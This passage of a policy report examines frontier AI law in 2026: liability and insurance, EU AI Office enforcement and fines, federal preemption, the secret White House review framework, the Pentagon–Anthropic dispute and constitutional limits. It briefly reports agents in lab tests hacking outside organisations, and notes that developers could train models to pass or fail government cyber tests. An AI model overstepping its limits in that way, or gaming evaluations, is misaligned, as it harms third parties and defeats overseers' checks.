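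Existing doctrine is a large obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. State courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but neither courts nor legislators can simply abolish the limit on multiples, because it comes from the Constitution.

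The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If it settled on 0.02 percent, the award would fall to $200 million, and at 2 percent it would be $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong. This is true, but a regulator can correct a bad estimate the following year, whereas a jury's verdict is hard to undo.

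Weil's scheme depends most on "warning shots", smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits. If only one risky deployment in ten produced such a case, the expected bill in his example would be $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Juries could correct this by awarding ten times as much, but $20 billion might bankrupt the company, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil accepts both limits, and would award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

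### Whether following the rules should protect a company

By default, obeying safety regulations helps a developer show that it took reasonable care but does not protect it from lawsuits. Some proposals would change that. Ball's proposal, for example, would protect developers that join a private oversight system from most lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In the grid case, a developer that had joined and followed the rules would probably owe the victims nothing.

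Amodei takes the opposite view in his November plan. According to Infocom, the plan would add safety rules to existing tort liability, and companies would remain liable even if they complied. Van der Merwe and colleagues also urge caution about shields, because a company that is safe from lawsuits once it meets the standard has less reason to exceed it. This matters more for AI than for an older industry, since nobody yet knows which precautions work. The best argument for a shield is that a company can plan around a published rule more easily than around what a jury may later think reasonable. Legislators could offer some of this predictability by making compliance stronger, but not conclusive, evidence of care.

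Protecting verifiers is easier to justify. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 contained a liability shield for independent verification organisations. The pending FRONTIER Act keeps one. A firm that earns $20 million a year from inspections cannot take on the risk of a $20 billion lawsuit, and without protection few would apply for a licence. But the shield also removes a reason to inspect carefully, so the government's own checks on verifiers matter more.

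### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Insurance makes a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer covering a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of $200 billion in claims must charge at least $200 million a year. If the developer convinces the insurer that the risk has halved, the premium should fall by about half. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under his proposal, a developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model.

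The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs American nuclear power. The owner of each nuclear site buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to roughly $165 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that limit, and Congress decides what to do. The limit is low compared with the cost of the Fukushima accident, which the Japanese government puts at roughly ten times as much.

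*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for events that cause, or easily could have caused, an AI catastrophe. Only developers would be liable, without proof of fault, and a cap would keep the risk insurable. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers did, and then to inspect developers and pay for safety research, because no competitor could take advantage of the results. Nuclear operators also police one another. Their joint safety institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the board warnings that the company had ignored.

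An AI pool would have far fewer members. If five developers each promised up to $10 billion, the pool could pay up to $50 billion, which would cover the grid attack but only 5 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

Weil objects that a cap leaves the public to bear the worst risks. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody can write rules that would do the same for a highly capable AI system, so developers need the strongest possible reason to work out how. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, and that a cap set well above the company's assets and backed by insurance makes the company pay more. Trout's argument is convincing for a developer worth $50 billion. For Google, whose parent company is worth trillions, a cap of $200 billion would reduce what victims could collect. Congress could avoid this by capping only the insurance and leaving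 the company's own assets exposed.

Insurers may not want to cover large-scale harm from AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. By November 2025, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Insurers can absorb one large claim but fear that a single faulty model could cause thousands at once. Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies since 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. That exclusion could apply to the grid attack if the customer worked for a foreign government. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI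 risks by late 2025, equal to 1.5 percent of the property damage in the grid case.

If private insurers refuse to cover AI risks, compulsory insurance effectively bans every developer that cannot cover itself. Insurers began to exclude terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so Congress required them to offer the cover again and agreed to pay part of any very large loss. Trout envisages a similar government backstop for the AI risks that private insurers cannot carry. Taxpayers would then share the cost of a catastrophe, so the government would need to charge developers for the protection, with higher charges for riskier models.

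## Which authorities enforce the rules

A court hears a liability claim only after somebody has suffered a loss and sued. Enforcement of the duties to write frameworks, admit auditors and report incidents depends on a public authority noticing a breach and acting on it.

No authority yet combines the legal access, technical skill, penalties and independence needed to enforce the rules on frontier AI developers. Suppose a developer promised three months of tests before releasing a model, and an official suspects that it stopped after three weeks. The official needs a legal right to see the test logs, and colleagues who can judge whether the tests were any good. The penalty has to exceed what the developer gained by releasing early. The official also needs enough independence to bring the case against a minister's wishes, perhaps because the developer is a national champion.

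### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the formal power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Office could only ask for cooperation until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

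The powers increase in severity, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

1. The Office can demand documents, such as test results and summaries of training data.
2. If the documents are not enough, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The provider must give access, which can include source code.
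3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in the worst case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before the second and third steps, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases.

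The Commission can also fine a provider without first suing it, though the provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing information and refusing access under the same cap, so a provider cannot lower the maximum fine by withholding evidence. Christoph reports a 1 percent cap for these refusals, but the legal text doesn't support this.

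The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 of the companies that received them had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. Other requests went to some of the most advanced developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

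In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over testing incidents that summer in which agents had hacked outside organisations. This is the nearest thing to an enforcement case. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not fined either company.

The Act excludes models still in research and development, so the Office's powers over unreleased models are uncertain. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, a provider could cite the exclusion to refuse access and let a court decide. If the provider won, the Office would have no power over some of the most capable models until their developers released them.

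A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, suggests that fines will take a while. It opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and fined the company €120 million two years later, in December 2025.

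American officials condemned that fine, and the State Department soon barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. President Trump had already threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Most frontier developers are American, so the Commission will have to consider the risk of a trade dispute before imposing any large fine under the AI Act. An agency separate from the Commission would find that pressure easier to ignore.

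### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act a few days before the fining powers began. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties on general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

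The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI changed who supervises products built on general-purpose AI models. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising an AI system if the same company or group makes both the system and the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it, while a national authority supervises a French startup's chatbot that runs on the same models. The Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

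According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people there about the systems it supervises. For models, it can only demand documents and access to the model. Officials might therefore be able to visit a developer's offices to ask about its chatbot but not about an unreleased model, although visits about unreleased models would have been more useful to investigators of the 2026 breaches.

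### Staff and money

The two AI Office units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models together employ 71 people. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. It also judged the Office's projected funding inadequate. The Office has no separate agency budget because it is part of a Commission department.

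The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests models with developers' consent. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Reliable figures for its current staff are hard to find. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

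Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its budget was almost nine times CAISI's 2024 allocation at recent exchange rates, but it still has no frontier law to enforce. The body with the strongest legal powers of the three has 71 people to cover frontier models, dozens of smaller providers and the products built on their models.

A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, which has a whistleblower tool and has also opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The complaints may reveal breaches that officials would otherwise miss, but reviewing them takes staff time.

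### What a breach would cost

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework to run a set of tests before release, but releases a model 90 days before finishing them. The table shows the maximum fine under each law for this release, counted as a single violation, and how long the developer would take to bring in that much revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this breach | Equivalent revenue |
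|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | $1 million per violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| SB 315, Illinois (framework duty from January 2028) | Reportedly $1 million for a first violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million | About 16 hours |
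| EU AI Act (in force) | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The federal figure is much higher than the state ones because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. The breach would still have to last more than four years for the federal maximum to reach the European one. Prosecutors might find several violations in the same conduct, such as a misleading public report as well as the broken promise, and each would add its own daily fine. The European figure is also a maximum, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

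If the model earns $10 million a day in profit, releasing it 90 days early brings in $900 million. A state fine would hardly matter to the company, and the federal fine would take a tenth of the gain. The maximum European fine would take all of it, but would deter the company only if it thought the Commission was likely enough to catch it and impose that fine. If the company puts that chance at 50 percent, the expected fine is $750 million, which is less than the gain.

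Fines of this size are therefore not enough to ensure compliance. Under the federal bill, the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. If this developer had to take the model off sale as a result, it could lose much more than the fine. In the EU, the power to restrict a model has the same effect.

### Who would bring a federal case

The FRONTIER Act would divide enforcement among several officials, few of them independent of the White House. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Under Secretary could not collect fines for breaches of the reporting and assessment duties. The US Attorney General, whom the President can also dismiss at will, would have to sue for them.

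State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law. This is a useful safeguard against a lenient administration, but the bill limits it. If California sued a developer and the US Attorney General then sued over the same violations, California's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. California's case could resume if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A weak but binding settlement might therefore end California's case too. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a state continue if the federal case made no progress within a set time.

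### Why preemption matters so much

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can make a federal rule a *ceiling*, which states may not exceed, or a *floor*, which they may build on. If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and California required reports within 24, a ceiling would void California's deadline and a floor would allow it.

Developers usually offer the same model across the country, so the strictest large state can in practice set the rules for everyone. Supporters of a ceiling consider this unfair to other states and costly for companies. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Democratic congressman Scott Peters praises the FRONTIER Act for its uniform standards. Brad Carson of ARI replies that state lawmakers have protected the public while Congress stalled, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation,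 opposes restricting those lawmakers. The three current state statutes are too similar to form much of a patchwork, but more states may legislate, and they need not all copy California.

Congress has already refused to preempt state AI laws without putting federal duties in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so in December 2025 Trump used one to put pressure on the states. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. Attorneys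 general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts.

The June draft offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Saxena gives two examples from outside frontier safety, a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would displace state rules for AI developers on three subjects:

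- transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models;
- third-party audits and independent verification;
- incident reporting.

According to the summary, the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors and their own purchasing rules. For example, California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach could probably go ahead because it rests on public nuisance and unfair competition claims.

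If preemption took effect as soon as the bill became law, a developer could stop following SB 53 before the federal requirements began. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish federal frameworks. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

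Outdated federal rules are a harder problem, because under a ceiling only the federal government could tighten them. If efficient models fell below the compute threshold, the Under Secretary could not lower it, and the states could not impose these duties on those models.

Trahan's planned revisions would make the bill preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The federal law would then be close to a minimum standard, and states could correct Congress's mistakes by passing stricter laws. Companies would get little relief, since a developer that obeys the stricter law usually satisfies the weaker one too. Courts would also have to decide which law is stricter, and each may be stricter in some ways. SB 53 allows more time for incident reports than the federal bill would, but it covers some companies that spend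 too little on AI to count as large under the bill. Comparing the laws duty by duty would give clearer results than comparing them as a whole.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026. It called the approach "reverse federalism", in which states work out the rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally. Congress would base the law on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and preempt state rules on the same frontier safety risks. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit and would have no blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm.

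Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the blueprint would make developers submit models to CAISI for evaluation before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's capacity would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be. If five developers each released six frontier models a year and each evaluation took a team of ten people six weeks, the evaluations would take 180 team-weeks. At 45 working weeks a year, that would require four teams, or 40 people. At $300,000 each for pay and overheads, they would cost $12 million, more than CAISI's whole allocation in 2024, before any spending on computing power or designing new tests.

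Khan's main objection is that Congress could preempt state laws, which takes one vote, before there are agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Those methods don't exist yet and may take years to develop. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, under which officials had still not settled which incidents were reportable four years later.

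CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Some cooperation is unavoidable because those companies have expertise that the government lacks, but they would have an interest in easy tests. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. Government assessments would require a much larger CAISI, but they would prevent developers from choosing who examines them.

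The blueprint has merits as a starting point, especially its use of existing state disclosure rules. But its bargain over preemption would immediately give companies the national standard they want, while the public would have to wait until CAISI is able to carry out its role.

### Federal bills after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said in September that the House might vote on a combined AI package in December. Eleven related bills had cleared the House Science Committee by then, but AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not agreed on which ideas to enact or whether to preempt the states. Like the Sanders-Casar ban, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

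Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, opponents can use the filibuster, which keeps debate open unless 60 senators vote to end it, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. They could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes and all Democrats agree, they would need the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

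Trump prefers to let the industry police itself, but he also wants federal law to preempt state laws, so he might sign a bill that strongly preempted state laws even if it imposed new duties on developers. Trahan's revision would make the bill more attractive to Democrats who want to protect state laws, but it would remove much of what Trump and the companies would gain from it.

Several other proposals are pending, including mandatory incident reporting and a testing process led by the standards agency that houses CAISI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, will enter the House with plans for independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them. The firm expects openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the timing of any law uncertain because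 of divided government. Chip export controls may advance first, because their supporters hope to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

States face fewer obstacles. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states in November. They also won the attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and the winners will be able to enforce whatever laws their legislatures pass.

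## Legal limits on the government's own power

An authority that can make a frontier developer obey can also favour one company or punish another for its opinions. The main protection against this is the rule of law, the principle that officials must themselves act within the law. A regulator that respects it:

- publishes its rules before applying them;
- gives reasons for its decisions;
- treats similar cases alike;
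- hears the people affected, before acting if possible;
- accepts review by an independent court.

American law contains versions of all five. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish their general rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. But there are large exceptions for military and foreign affairs. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from review under the 1946 Act, and courts can normally review only final decisions. Much of what the government did about frontier models in 2026 fell within these exceptions.

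### The unpublished review framework

On 4 August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to present the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. It may also limit employees' access to their own company's model during the review, which can last up to 30 days.

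The review framework's test is classified, so the director of the National Security Agency could tell a company that its model had crossed the threshold without disclosing what the threshold was. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who wrote a code of laws and kept it a state secret. The framework is less extreme, because the June executive order that called for it is public and a developer can ask whether its model is covered. But a startup that was not at the meeting cannot base its plans on the answer.

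Equal treatment is hard to check when outsiders don't know which "trusted partners" get early access to a model. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that they have done so, but the public has no way to rule it out.

A hearing and court review are also doubtful, because a voluntary scheme may never produce a final decision that anyone can challenge. A security firm left off the list has received no order, and a developer that delays a release at officials' request has formally chosen to do so. The executive order does not specify what happens to a company that declines, and according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), this leaves agencies room to create incentives. In July,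 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the June letter to Anthropic had needed no formal approval from other departments.

The government has good security reasons to keep some of this secret. If officials published the questions in their cyber test, developers could train models to pass it or to fail it. Attackers might also learn from the questions which weaknesses the government fears most. If officials published a list of trusted partners, foreign intelligence services would know whom to target to steal an unreleased model.

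In September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. In their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold some portions but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argue that sharing the framework with only the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

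The groups have the better argument, because most of what they want is not sensitive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the general kinds of attack a power plant must withstand, such as an armed assault with help from an insider, but withholds details that would help an attacker. The administration could likewise keep its test questions secret while publishing the criteria for choosing partners, the deadlines, the name of the official who decides and a way to appeal. It could give congressional committees the partners' names in confidence.

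### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with its Claude models since 2024 and won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

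The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even if unrelated to defence. The formal designations, under two statutes, came on 3 March.

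Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Designation under a defence procurement statute, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk under the statute | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
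| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The government won, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on how thin the government's file was. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated three days after the public announcements. In the memorandum, the government complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. The government later conceded that Anthropic had no access to the model once it was deployed. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

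The majority in Washington reviewed the same weeks and found no retaliation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon kept working with it until it refused the "all lawful uses" term. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the dispute was essentially contractual, in an opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

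He also held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The Pentagon could therefore worry that a defence system running on Claude would "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). This is the government's best point, because a general cannot plan around a system whose supplier decides which lawful orders it will carry out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute similarly argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to this uncertainty (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026).

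It explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but not why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts. Only the California case involved that wider boycott, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, though they still disagree about why the government acted. It is also unclear whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government could reply that OpenAI accepted lawful-use wording that Anthropic would not.

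On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The California injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott, though the government may appeal.

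### Penalties through procurement

A government can usually choose its suppliers as freely as any other customer, which makes procurement an easy way to punish a company without passing a law. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That is far more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, which California can collect only by going to court. Anthropic had broken no law and got no hearing before the designation took effect.

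The Washington ruling makes this power very broad. National Law Review notes that a software company might now count as a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the statute for sabotage and deception, not for an American company that openly restricts its product. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former officials say developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any that the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. That would work against frontier AI laws, which are meant to encourage safeguards.

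The government needs some power to restrict AI suppliers. It has restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, treat as a sign that supply-chain powers are becoming more important. Congress could keep the power for such cases and still require a hearing before the government uses it against an American supplier, except in an emergency. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably have waited a few weeks for a hearing.

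### Whether safety disclosures are compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Other compelled speech often faces strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

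A developer challenging SB 53 would argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is an opinion about a controversial subject. It could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court applied strict scrutiny even though those assessments were confidential, so SB 53's confidential reports on internal use may also face strict scrutiny.

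California would reply that the law blocked in *NetChoice* pushed companies to judge and restrict other people's speech, whereas SB 53 concerns the physical dangers of a company's own product. A developer also chooses its own thresholds and need not call its model dangerous. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block another California law while xAI's challenge to it continued. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the judge found that it did not require xAI to state its opinions.

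That ruling only partly helps California, because it concerned facts about training data, while estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires judgement. Requirements to publish test results and describe security procedures should therefore be easier to defend than a requirement to estimate risk. A legislature worried about this could ask developers for test results and leave the risk estimate to an outside assessor.

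### Whether weights and outputs are protected speech

If publishing a model's weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, which courts view with great suspicion. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

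Researchers who publish weights can say they are sharing knowledge, as the professor in *Junger* was. The counterargument is that nobody can read 400 billion numbers the way programmers read source code. *Corley* is the better guide for a law aimed at a model's ability to attack power grids. Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that this standard applied to the law forcing TikTok's sale or closure and upheld the law on national security grounds. No court seems to have decided whether a frontier model's weights are speech.

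A model's outputs raise a different problem because no person chose the words. Developers argue that they shape a model's answers much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and that users have a right to receive information regardless of who or what produced it. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. People who use AI to express themselves have stronger protection. In August 2025, another federal judge struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes.

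The reason for a restriction may matter more than the legal status of the output. An order to stop a model from writing working cyberattacks would have a good chance of surviving in court, while an order to change its answers about the President would probably fail. But a developer could challenge such a demand only by revealing the demand and risking retaliation, which is another reason to make the review framework public.

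### How much Congress may leave to an agency

Only Congress can make federal laws, but it may let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), it voted six to three to uphold a system in which the communications regulator decides how much telephone companies must pay towards universal service.

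The pending FRONTIER Act would ask officials to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Opponents could argue that Congress would be avoiding the central policy choice. Defenders could answer that the Court has accepted standards as vague as "the public interest", and that the bill names the risks, sets starting thresholds and puts time limits on emergency orders. After *Consumers' Research*, the defenders would probably win.

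The FRONTIER Act's use of private verifiers is also likely to survive a legal challenge. The telephone system relies on a private company to calculate the payments, and the Court accepted this because the regulator keeps the final decision. A verifier could recommend corrections but could not stop a model. A future law that let private bodies write binding rules, as some proposals for regulatory markets would, would face a more serious challenge.

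Officials run a larger legal risk when they stretch an old statute to cover AI. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency powers act did not authorise Trump's tariffs. The export-control letter to Anthropic would have been vulnerable to similar reasoning. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so no court has ruled on delegation under one.

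### State laws and interstate commerce

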